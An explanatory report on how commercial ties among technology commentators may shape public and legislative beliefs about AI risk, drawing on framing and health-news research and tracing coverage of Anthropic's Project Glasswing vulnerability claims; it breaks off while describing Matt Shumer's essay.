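# Commercial ties in technology commentary and their effect on beliefs about AI risk

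## What is commercially entangled commentary, and how could it shape beliefs about AI risk?

Some people who comment on technology through newspapers, newsletters, podcasts, research institutes and social media have a commercial entanglement, meaning a tie that lets them gain or lose by what they say about a company or an issue. AI companies and their investors pay for favourable attention. Foundations and campaign groups that consider AI dangerous also fund journalists, researchers and video makers.

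Most people cannot test for themselves whether an AI system could escape human control or take over their job, so they depend on other people's accounts. Legislators are in much the same position. If commercial ties bias those accounts, they might also influence public opinion and law. Whether they do is an empirical question with several parts, and showing that the ties exist answers only one of them.

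### Kinds of tie

The US Federal Trade Commission (2025) calls commercial ties between an endorser and a seller "material connections" when they might change how much weight an audience gives the endorsement and the audience would not expect them. A blogger who reviews coffee makers and earns a share of each sale needs to tell readers, even if no manufacturer influenced the reviews. An obvious commercial at the start of a podcast needs no disclosure, because listeners already assume that someone paid for it.

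Ownership gives the most control, since an owner can hire and dismiss the people who speak. OpenAI, for example, bought TBPN, a technology talk show. Shares are less visible, as with the doctor in the Commission's guides who recommends an anti-snoring product and owns part of the company behind it. Employment can be just as hard to spot. The guides describe a robot maker's employee who praises its products in an online forum whose members do not know about the job. Grants are the usual tie in research and nonprofit journalism. Goodwin, Joseff and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Political Relational Influencers* that funders including the Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network support research at the university centre behind their study.

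Sponsored content is material that a company or group pays for and that appears in the style of a commentator's ordinary work. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) relays a CNBC report that creators have been paid up to $600,000 to promote AI. Commissions usually come through affiliate links, which are tracked links that earn their publisher money when a reader buys or signs up, as the coffee blogger's links do. With early access, a company lets a reviewer try a product before the public can. This involves no payment, but the Commission counts it as a benefit.

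The cash value of a tie is a poor guide to its strength. Early access costs a company almost nothing, but a reviewer who depends on it has a reason to stay on good terms. Goodwin and colleagues point out that political influencers sometimes take their reward in campaign merchandise or social standing, which makes disclosure rules harder to write. (Disclosure is a statement to the audience that a commentator has a commercial tie to the subject, ideally naming who paid.)

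### Frames, agenda-setting and hype

A commercial tie could change which facts a commentator picks, even if every sentence is true. Communication researchers call the result a frame, a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, who is responsible and what people should do about it. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) gives the example of the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters using it presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, passed moral judgment on them and commended US support for the other side.

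What a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes, one with a certain result and the other a gamble with the same average outcome. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When told that 400 people would die under that programme, 22% did. However, the participants had little information except the wording, and news readers usually have more. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anyone.

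Agenda-setting, the influence of media on which issues people think about rather than what they conclude, has experimental support. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American outlets and had groups of them publish articles on approved subjects on randomly chosen dates. Twitter discussion of the broad policy areas rose by about 62.7% of one day's normal volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. That is a large increase for small outlets, although people can post about a subject without changing their minds about it.

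Hype is harder to define. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, uses the word only for exaggerated promises and calls exaggerated warnings "alarmism". Other scholars use "hype" for both. One of their examples is a 1995 news story suggesting that 60 million Americans on a class of blood-pressure drugs might be raising their risk of a heart attack by 60%. The danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease, and the studies covered only short-acting versions of the drugs at unusually high doses. The story omitted both facts, and some patients stopped taking their medicine.

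The wider sense suits AI better, because commentators exaggerate in both directions and the test in either case is whether the claim goes beyond the evidence available at the time. Applying this test takes judgement, because every forecast goes beyond present evidence to some degree and, as Intemann argues, how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

### The claims about AI risk

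Five claims recur in commentary on AI, and each tends to have its own frame. The remedies below are the usual ones, but many commentators combine them.

| Claim | The problem | Who or what is responsible | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act in ways that people cannot correct | Developers who build faster than they can make systems safe | Mandatory testing, limits on development, pauses |
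| Misuse | People use AI for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or propaganda | Criminals, hostile states, weak safeguards | Restricted access, monitoring |
| Job loss | AI replaces workers faster than they find new work | Employers and AI companies | Retraining, taxes, income support |
| Present harms | AI systems already discriminate, mislead or invade privacy | Flawed data, careless deployment | Audits, liability, civil-rights law |
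| Losing a race with China | A rival state gains a military or economic lead | Regulation and slow construction at home | Lighter rules, more computing power, export controls |

Loss of control includes existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The claim about China is in tension with concern about this risk, because it implies that restraint is the danger.

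In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31.1% malicious use, 20.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% failures and limits of AI safety. An article could count in more than one category. These figures are only a rough guide to how often the five claims appear, because job loss shares a category with environmental damage and losing a race has no category of its own.

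The categories also hide disagreement. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets both covered discrimination at length, but the left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that turn down applicants of color, and the right-leaning ones about chatbots biased against conservatives. On safety failures, left-leaning outlets stressed guardrails that break easily, while right-leaning outlets stressed extinction and loss of control. Politics alone could therefore produce large differences in how commentators present AI risk, and anyone comparing commentators with and without commercial ties has to rule out that explanation first.

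### Five links from a tie to a policy

The argument that money shapes beliefs about AI risk, and then law, depends on five claims: a commercial tie exists, it alters content, people see that content, their beliefs change as a result, and policy then changes. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

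To show that a tie exists, investigators need a contract, a payment record, a company filing or an admission, which can be hard to find. Even an admission can be easy to miss. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a political campaign effort in which the disclosures ended up in the hidden section of the comments. Where no record is public, investigators infer payment from patterns in the posts. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) concludes that companies or groups have "likely" paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that mostly favour the AI industry. Most of the posts carried no label, though one was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI, a dark-money group (a politically active nonprofit that need not publish its donors' names). Such a pattern is good grounds for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence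 than a record of payment. Model Republic also has an interest of its own, because its publisher, The Midas Project, is a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

To show that a commercial tie alters content, researchers need to know what the commentator would have said without it. The best substitute is to compare the commentator's work before and after the tie began, or to compare it with the work of similar commentators who covered the same event without a tie. A contract that gives the sponsor approval over the script would also serve as evidence. The Federal Trade Commission uses two versions of a headphone review site to distinguish ties that determine content from ties that do not. In the first, manufacturers pay for higher rankings, and the Commission holds that even disclosure would not cure the deception. In the second, the site earns affiliate commission but does not sell rankings.

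To measure exposure, researchers need to know how many real people watched or read the commentary, and have some idea of who they were. The number of posts is a poor substitute. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some political campaigns hire firms that pay little-known creators small sums for hundreds of nearly identical posts, in the hope that one goes viral. Most of those posts may reach almost nobody.

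The strongest way to test whether content changes beliefs is to assign people at random to see it or not, then measure their views. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with a major news outlet, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Editorial choices had large effects on what readers knew, and sponsored content on the same sites, which anyone can buy, had only modestly smaller effects. Neither detectably changed political attitudes or policy preferences. The experiments did not concern AI, and they measured short-term effects, so repeated exposure could still change attitudes slowly. Even so, the results put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that paid messages persuade people.

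Showing that commentary affected policy requires tracing it through speeches, hearings or the text of bills, and some reason to think the outcome would otherwise have been different. Legislators and their staff also read newsletters and listen to podcasts, so a frame could influence a bill without changing public opinion, for example by narrowing the options they consider. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage offered a choice between war now and sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait got little publicity and so won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

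### Rival explanations

Suppose a study finds that commentators with industry money play down the risk of losing control of AI, and that their audiences worry about it less. The money might explain both findings, but at least three other explanations fit the same correlation.

Sponsors may pick people who already agree with them. This selection effect is likely to be common, because a willing advocate is easier to hire than a reluctant one. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, say that payment and genuine belief "can and often do coexist". A commentator's output from before the first payment would help show whether they already held the sponsor's view. Even a grant that doesn't change a commentator's views can still affect how much of each view people see, by letting that commentator publish daily while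 an equally sincere opponent gives up and finds other work.

Real advances in AI may drive both commentary and belief. When a striking new model comes out, companies spend more on promotion, critics publish more warnings and the public pays more attention, all in the same week. Spending and worry would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The random publication dates in the experiment by King, Schneer and White matter because they did not depend on events such as model releases.

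Public worry may instead cause the spending. An industry group has the most reason to buy reassuring videos when opinion is turning against it, and a foundation that fears AI may give more once the public starts to listen. News outlets also write partly what their readers already want, which is one reason Anand and colleagues distrust non-experimental data on media influence. If worry rose before the campaign began, the campaign did not start it, although it might have prolonged it.

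### Why an interested source can still be right

A commentator's financial interest in a claim does not make the claim false. Commentators with financial ties argue on both sides of many AI questions, including whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China. If a tie were enough to refute a claim, then the claim that these sales harm American security and its denial would both be false, which is impossible.

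What a tie can do is reduce how much a person's word counts as evidence. Take a listener who thinks it 50% likely that a certain AI product is safe. A reviewer without a tie would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it were not. On hearing that reviewer's approval, the listener should move to 75%. A sponsored reviewer might call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not, and the same words should move the listener only to about 54%. Even a reviewer who would give the same praise whatever the facts leaves the listener at 50%. The endorsement is then worthless, but it is no evidence of danger. (The figures are invented; in practice nobody knows them, which is most of the difficulty.)

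This applies to testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker's honesty. Other people can inspect an argument or a dataset whoever paid for it, and the question then is what the commentator left out. Intemann recounts a dispute over the plastics chemical BPA that shows how such a check can go. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA leaching from plastic cages had damaged the eggs of laboratory mice, and she began to warn the public. Industry representatives called her an alarmist. They had an obvious interest, but they also had a fair point, because her study was small in scope and results in mice may not hold for people. They cited studies in which BPA was toxic to humans only at very high doses, but those studies had not looked for the harm Hunt was warning about, which was changes to cells and to the reproductive system.

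## How does a laboratory's announcement become news?

News about a new AI model usually starts with a text written by the company. Communication researchers call such texts "information subsidies" because they save reporters work. Reporters have more reason to use them when editors want more stories in less time. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) describes this pressure.

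### From company post to short clip

Laboratories typically announce a model with a short post for the public and a longer technical document for specialists. On the day of the announcement, only the company's staff can test most of the claims, because few other people have the model. Outsiders can still compare the two documents. Test conditions, failure rates and admissions of doubt tend to appear only in the longer one.

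Some reporters get the material early under an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time. That gives them hours or days to call independent experts, who can usually judge only whether the claims sound plausible. The company also decides which reporters to invite, so its sharpest critics may be missing from the first day's coverage. Reviewers with early access to the model can run it on their own tasks, but they cannot easily check how often a rare failure occurs. Some of them also profit from the access.

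Wire agencies sell the same story to many outlets, so one reporter's wording can reach many readers. Trade reporters know the subject better than wire reporters. Both can read documents and call people, but on deadline they rarely test anything themselves. Attribution is easy to lose, especially in headlines, as when "the company says it found" becomes "it found".

Newsletter writers often have more room, and a specialist among them may read the technical document closely. Many add a verdict, which later writers can repeat without the reasons. People who make short clips often work from someone else's headline and have little means of checking it. A thirty-second clip has room for about one number, usually without the denominator or who did the counting.

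### What research on health news found

The best measurements of such losses come from health news, where researchers can compare a story with the study behind it. Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles and 668 news stories. They compared the releases and stories with the journal articles to find three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims from correlational research, and claims about people based on studies of animals or cells. "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" would count as an exaggeration if the journal article said only that the two were associated.

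| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that critics blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. Scientists share the responsibility, because universities rarely send out a release without their approval. Exaggeration also didn't clearly lead to more coverage. Of the releases with inflated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

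The study does not prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. A press officer and a reporter might each overstate a striking result, even if the reporter never opened the release. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they note other evidence that press releases are the main source of science news. Their baseline, the journal article, is also imperfect. A fair press release looks inflated if the article is overcautious, and the comparison misses any exaggeration that was already in the article.

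Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested cause directly by suggesting changes to press releases before publication. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases, which they randomly assigned to four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. For the second, they suggested an extra sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and a control group received a suggested synonym that didn't affect the meaning. The press offices could refuse the changes. Two researchers who did not know which group each release was in then coded 2,257 news items.

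Where the researchers had suggested new wording, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% where they had not. This small difference was statistically significant, but the differences for the stories' main claims (62% compared with 60%) and for caveats about cause (15% compared with 10%) were not.

Sorting the releases by their final wording gives much larger gaps. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it did not. A caveat appeared in 20% of news items when the release had one and in under 1% when it did not. However, press offices chose the final wording, so this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. Offices that write carefully may also handle different research or deal with more careful reporters.

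The randomised result is weak partly because press offices had already changed their habits. Many drafts were cautious before any suggestion arrived, and *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports an improvement after the 2014 study. Release headlines matched the evidence 76% of the time in the groups with suggested wording and 70% in the others, and a six-point gap between the releases could hardly produce a large gap in the news. Even the small effect on headlines is puzzling. Releases that received only the new wording did no better than the controls (49% against 52%), while those that received both suggestions reached 62%. The trial was too small to explain the difference.

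There is strong evidence that news stories resemble the press releases they are based on, but only slight experimental evidence that changing the release changes the news. The trial also found no sign that cautious wording reduces coverage, since 55% of releases attracted coverage with or without the suggested wording.

These results should be applied to AI with some care, because a university press release normally has a peer-reviewed article behind it, while an AI company often writes both the summary and the technical document. Comparing the summary with the technical document would catch a claim that is stronger in the summary, but not one that the company exaggerated in both.

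### What AI coverage looks like

In 2018 the Reuters Institute at Oxford published *An Industry-Led Debate*, an early study of British coverage of AI. As Allaham and colleagues summarise it, right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. That was four years before ChatGPT, and the division may not have lasted. Allaham and colleagues also cite a later study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI that found no strong polarisation, and a Dutch study that found business newspapers more favourable to AI than national ones.

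Their own 2025 study covers a period when AI was much bigger news, and it shows how much the emphasis on particular risks varies by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. American outlets gave less attention to malicious use than outlets in any of the other five countries. Within the United States, 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-wing outlets, though the two sides focused on different victims.

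Of nearly 21,000 articles that described any effect of AI, about 59% described at least one harm. But the researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had located, partly because of paywalls, and they had excluded sites that distribute press releases. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about subscription newspapers, and none about company text that press-release sites publish unchanged.

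In *The Many Morals of AI* (October 2026), Piper and Pearman compared North American coverage of AI with English-language news from China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles leaned towards morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and away from morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation.

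North American articles about AI are more often negative than those from other regions, but North American news is more negative in general, and its AI coverage is less negative than the rest. To check whether journalists there were unusually worried about AI, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that their search for "AI" had caught but that were not mainly about the technology (some were about Air India). In North America, 40.8% of these were negative, compared with 33.1% of the articles about AI. In the other regions, no more than 14.7% of AI articles were negative.

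The North American lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 when the researchers adjusted for the tone of each article. That adjustment may have removed some of the concern about AI that they wanted to measure, since a story warning that AI harms people is negative partly because of the warning. The comparison with other news does not have this problem and is the better evidence.

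Coverage can rely heavily on industry sources and still be this negative. A product launch can determine what reporters write about that week, but they can still call a critic or lead with the harm. Sometimes the company itself makes the alarming claim (whether such warnings also serve as marketing is a separate dispute). Criticism also often comes from rivals or firms that sell a remedy. A story can be hostile to a product and still take every figure from the manufacturer. Counting industry sources shows who supplies the facts and the subject, but researchers need to measure tone separately.

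### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The project would let eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations use the model to repair their software first, with up to $100 million of free use. In the same announcement, the company reported continuing talks with US officials and argued that the United States and its allies must keep their lead in AI.

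*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post that Anthropic published the same day, was more guarded. It said that over 99% of the flaws still had no patch and so could not be safely described, which made some of its claims "difficult to verify". Contractors had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on the assumption that the remaining reports would hold up about as well.

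The researchers published hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of each hidden report. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that nobody has altered the text. A match proves that the company had the report in April, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

Anthropic's public post showcased a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Anthropic's other text, Carlini and colleagues add a caveat that the post omitted, that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack.

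#### The first headlines

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, repeated the main claims the same day. Its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) called the model "a fundamentally new model class". AWS, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, and all three sell access to the model. A reporter looking for a second source would have found several companies that knew the model well and had a commercial reason to praise it.

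Independent writers were often careful about attribution. On the first day, the programmer Simon Willison titled a blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), but he still presented the model's abilities as Anthropic's claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also presented them as Anthropic's claim and pointed readers to the 244-page document on the model. In Forbes, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) attributed the count of flaws to the company, but called the project a breakthrough without attribution in both the headline and the text.

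Facts changed in accounts further from the source. Skila AI opened its account with a model "so dangerous they refused to release it", gave the wrong launch date and put the number of companies involved at ten. It then presented "181 working Firefox exploits", meaning working methods of attack, as the number that changed everything. In the technical post, 181 is the number of successful attempts in a test on flaws that Firefox's developers had already patched, not the number of separate flaws in the browser.

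#### Official reactions and outside tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test the model, which most reporters could not do. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a "step up" from earlier models, with the largest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. Trade reporters covered the limits as well as the gains. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* said the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks. The Decoder reported the institute's ordinary advice about patching and access controls, and its joint guidance for defenders with the National Cyber Security Centre.

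Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later examined the parts of Anthropic's claim separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of skill at building exploits, and put the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, reports of severe flaws from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

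#### How the counts drifted

Sceptics' headlines could also go beyond the evidence. On 16 April, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported a count by VulnCheck, a security firm. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Only nine days had passed since the launch, and Anthropic's policy allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so the count would have been low whether or not the company's claims were true.

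Wording caused confusion in both Anthropic's announcement and the news coverage. In May Anthropic wrote that it had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read). Openwall (2026) pointed out that this meant Anthropic had reported the flaws privately to the people who maintain the software, not published them. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws. The headline of Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* called these flaws CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue that most newly found flaws do not yet have.

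By October the total was far larger. The full headline of The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) included the words "as Glasswing Finds 129,000 Flaws". The article itself attributed the number to Anthropic and quoted the company's explanation that its data came from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic considered the figure an undercount.

#### VulnCheck's review

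On 9 November Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck published a harsh assessment of the project's first seven months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) set 217 flaws marked as fixed against 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". Two days later Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, added that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Both drew on Anthropic's public records of its open-source work. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, and the last row comes from its ledger, the public list of individual findings:

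| What the number counts | Findings |
|---|---|
| Everything the models flagged, before any check | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have patched | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

Garrity's arithmetic is right, but the comparison is unfair to Anthropic. Most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, up from 6% in May. Poireault's article omits the 629 figure and puts the fixed share of all findings at under 0.5%, but 217 out of 37,966 is nearly 0.6%. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares the review with Anthropic's dashboard and notes the difference between 217 and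 629.

Garrity also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs he traced to Anthropic, and infers that the danger was overstated. That is weak evidence, because the project was meant to repair flaws before attackers found them. Harmless flaws and successful repairs would both result in few attacks.

His complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without review by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. Anthropic's advertised accuracy of 94.2% applies only to findings that outside firms reviewed, so it does not cover reports like these. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains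 that the figure also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

Every party to this dispute has something to sell. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as KIberblick points out, ended its review with an advertisement for its own products. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning service and used the article to mention its better repair rate. These interests did less damage than they might have because Anthropic had published its counts and definitions, so anyone could redo the calculations.

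The April claim has held up in part. Outside firms engaged by Anthropic have confirmed thousands of real flaws. How many are severe depends on who rates them. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. These figures all concern open-source software. The 129,000 flaws in the October headline came from partners. They can repair their own products without telling anyone, and outsiders have no comparable way to check that number.

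## How do commentators earn money from the companies they discuss?

Several firms that judged Anthropic's Project Glasswing sold their own security products. Most AI commentators have no such products, but AI companies can pay them through fees, commissions, advertising or hospitality, and some own shares in the companies they discuss. The incentives differ because commentators must do something different under each arrangement to keep earning money.

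### Sponsorship fees

The simplest arrangement is a flat fee for an agreed set of posts or videos. In February 2026 CNBC reported that Microsoft and Google were paying some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns of several months. According to Shibu's summary of the report, *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (2026), many AI brands also pay up to $100,000 a post for shorter campaigns. CNBC's sources described what some creators receive, so the figures don't show what a typical deal pays.

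*Microsoft bets on influencers like Alix Earle to close the gap* (Forgash, 2025) reports that Microsoft hired lifestyle influencers to promote its chatbot Copilot to people under 30. Earle, who has 12.6 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, plans ideas with Microsoft but is free to improvise. In one video, captioned "Copilot is my mentor & therapist" and tagged #copilotpartner, she asked Copilot how to look younger. It drew 15.4 million views on TikTok. Neither Microsoft nor the influencers would reveal the fees. If Microsoft had paid $100,000 for the post, the top rate in CNBC's report, each view would have cost about two-thirds of a cent.

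A flat fee does not depend on sales, so a creator can mention a product's faults without losing money on that contract. But the company decides whom to hire again, so a creator who hopes for a second campaign has a reason to avoid criticism that could put the company off.

These fees are small compared with what the companies spend on advertising. Shibu cites the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate that generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on US digital advertising in 2025, up 126% in a year. A $500,000 campaign is less than 0.05% of that, but it could easily exceed a creator's income from all other sources. AJ Eckstein, whose agency Creator Match arranges such deals, told CNBC that some of the bigger companies have so much money that they "don't care to negotiate".

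Spending on influencers is also growing quickly from a low base. Ramp's *AI companies are using influencers to market like consumer brands* uses data from the company's business of handling other firms' spending. Across all businesses, influencers' share of marketing budgets rose from about 0.4% in 2023 to 1.5% in 2026. AI and software companies spend 2.4% of their marketing budgets on influencers and account for 28.2% of all spending on creators, second to consumer brands at 43%. Ramp does not separate AI companies from other software firms, so AI companies' own share of creator spending is below 28.2%.

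Some creators refuse AI deals. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, told CNBC that he immediately turns down any he is offered. He rejected $20,000 to promote image-generation tools and said he would have refused a higher offer too, because he could not support something that would make it "harder for normal people to make a living".

Refusals like his are one source of the selection effect, because they leave sponsors with creators who worry less about job loss.

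### Affiliate links and advertising

With an affiliate link, the creator earns money only when somebody buys. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty, in *Is affiliate marketing disclosed to consumers on social media?*, explain how this works with a YouTube video about Blue Apron, an online grocery service. Their post, from Princeton in 2018, predates the AI boom, but the mechanism applies equally to a software subscription:

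1. The video describes Blue Apron as efficient and cheaper than shopping in a store. A link in the description offers $30 off a first order.
2. A viewer clicks the link. Instead of going straight to Blue Apron, the browser passes through five redirects run by Impact, an affiliate marketing company.
3. Affiliate links carry information that identifies the creator and the merchant. In a link to Amazon, for example, the creator's name follows the word "tag" in the web address.
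4. The viewer reaches the shop. If they place an order, Impact connects the sale with the earlier click.
5. The creator receives a commission.

A viewer could easily notice only the discount.

Commissions give reviewers a more immediate financial reason to leave out criticism than flat fees do. Suppose 100,000 people watch a review of an AI tool, 1% of them buy a $20 subscription, and the reviewer keeps 20% of each sale. The reviewer earns $4,000. If a privacy warning would cut the share who buy to 0.8%, including it would cost the reviewer $800. A reviewer paid a flat fee of $4,000 would lose nothing immediately.

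News sites use affiliate links too. In September 2026, Tom's Guide published *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* under its standard notice that it may earn commission when readers buy through its links. The notice covers the whole site, so it does not show that Tom's Guide earns anything from ChatGPT.

Podcasts and newsletters usually charge advertisers a price per thousand listeners or subscribers. The price also depends on who is in the audience. A company that sells coding tools will pay more to reach 10,000 programmers than 10,000 gardeners. Some advertisers give the host a discount code and pay for each sale made with it, much like an affiliate link.

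Advertising rewards whatever brings in an audience, which can include frightening stories about AI. It can also discourage criticism of advertisers, especially when a publication has few of them. A newsletter with fifty advertisers can risk annoying one, but a newsletter for AI developers may find most of its likely sponsors among the companies it covers.

### Early access and paid trips

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI took a group of creators to a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley for what it called OpenAI Summer Camp. The company had invited them to test and promote a new work tool, according to SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* reports that they also got a session with a beekeeper and branded merchandise, and that rooms at the resort can cost more than $2,000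 a night. *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (Sataua, 2026) quotes an outside commentator's estimate of $10,000 a guest.

Many people online thought the trip was tone-deaf, given AI's environmental and economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had wanted to give creators hands-on experience with its tools and that technology companies do this all the time. Grace McCarrick, a guest who makes videos about workplace skills, wrote that she "didn’t for one second consider it could be controversial". She called her critics hypocrites for using smartphones and social platforms.

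The reaction creates an incentive in the other direction, because a creator who seems to have sold out may lose followers, and with them the audience that sponsors pay for. But angry posts are a poor measure of that loss, since the angriest people may never have followed the creator.

Early access to a model can be worth more to a reviewer than a stay at a resort. People search for reviews on the day a model comes out, and a reviewer who has already used it for a week can publish first. The company can withdraw access without breaking a contract or giving a reason. Early access also helps the audience, because someone who has used the model knows things about it that an outsider does not, but it makes the review less independent. Which effect is larger will vary from one reviewer to another.

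### Founders and investors as commentators

A founder or investor may be paid nothing for a post and still have far more at stake than a sponsored creator. Someone who owns 1% of a start-up gains $500,000 on paper if its valuation rises from $50 million to $100 million. That is as much as a creator receives for one of the large Microsoft or Google campaigns, but the owner has no sponsor and the post carries no sponsorship hashtag.

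Commentators who invest in the companies they discuss can also lose more by being wrong than those with no money invested. Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund, Situational Awareness, lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that his letter to investors nevertheless backed Anthropic and predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would lose its advantage over competitors. A manager who has just lost most of a fund has a strong reason to persuade clients that enormous gains are close. The fund's loss is weak evidence about his forecasts, since an investor can be right about a technology and wrong about prices.

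#### Matt Shumer's essay

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Fortune's shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compares the moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed everyone's life. Shumer writes that AI already does the technical part of his job and that no work done on a computer is safe in the medium term. He tells readers to build up savings, buy a $20-a-month subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, practise for an hour a day and follow him on X for news of the best model.

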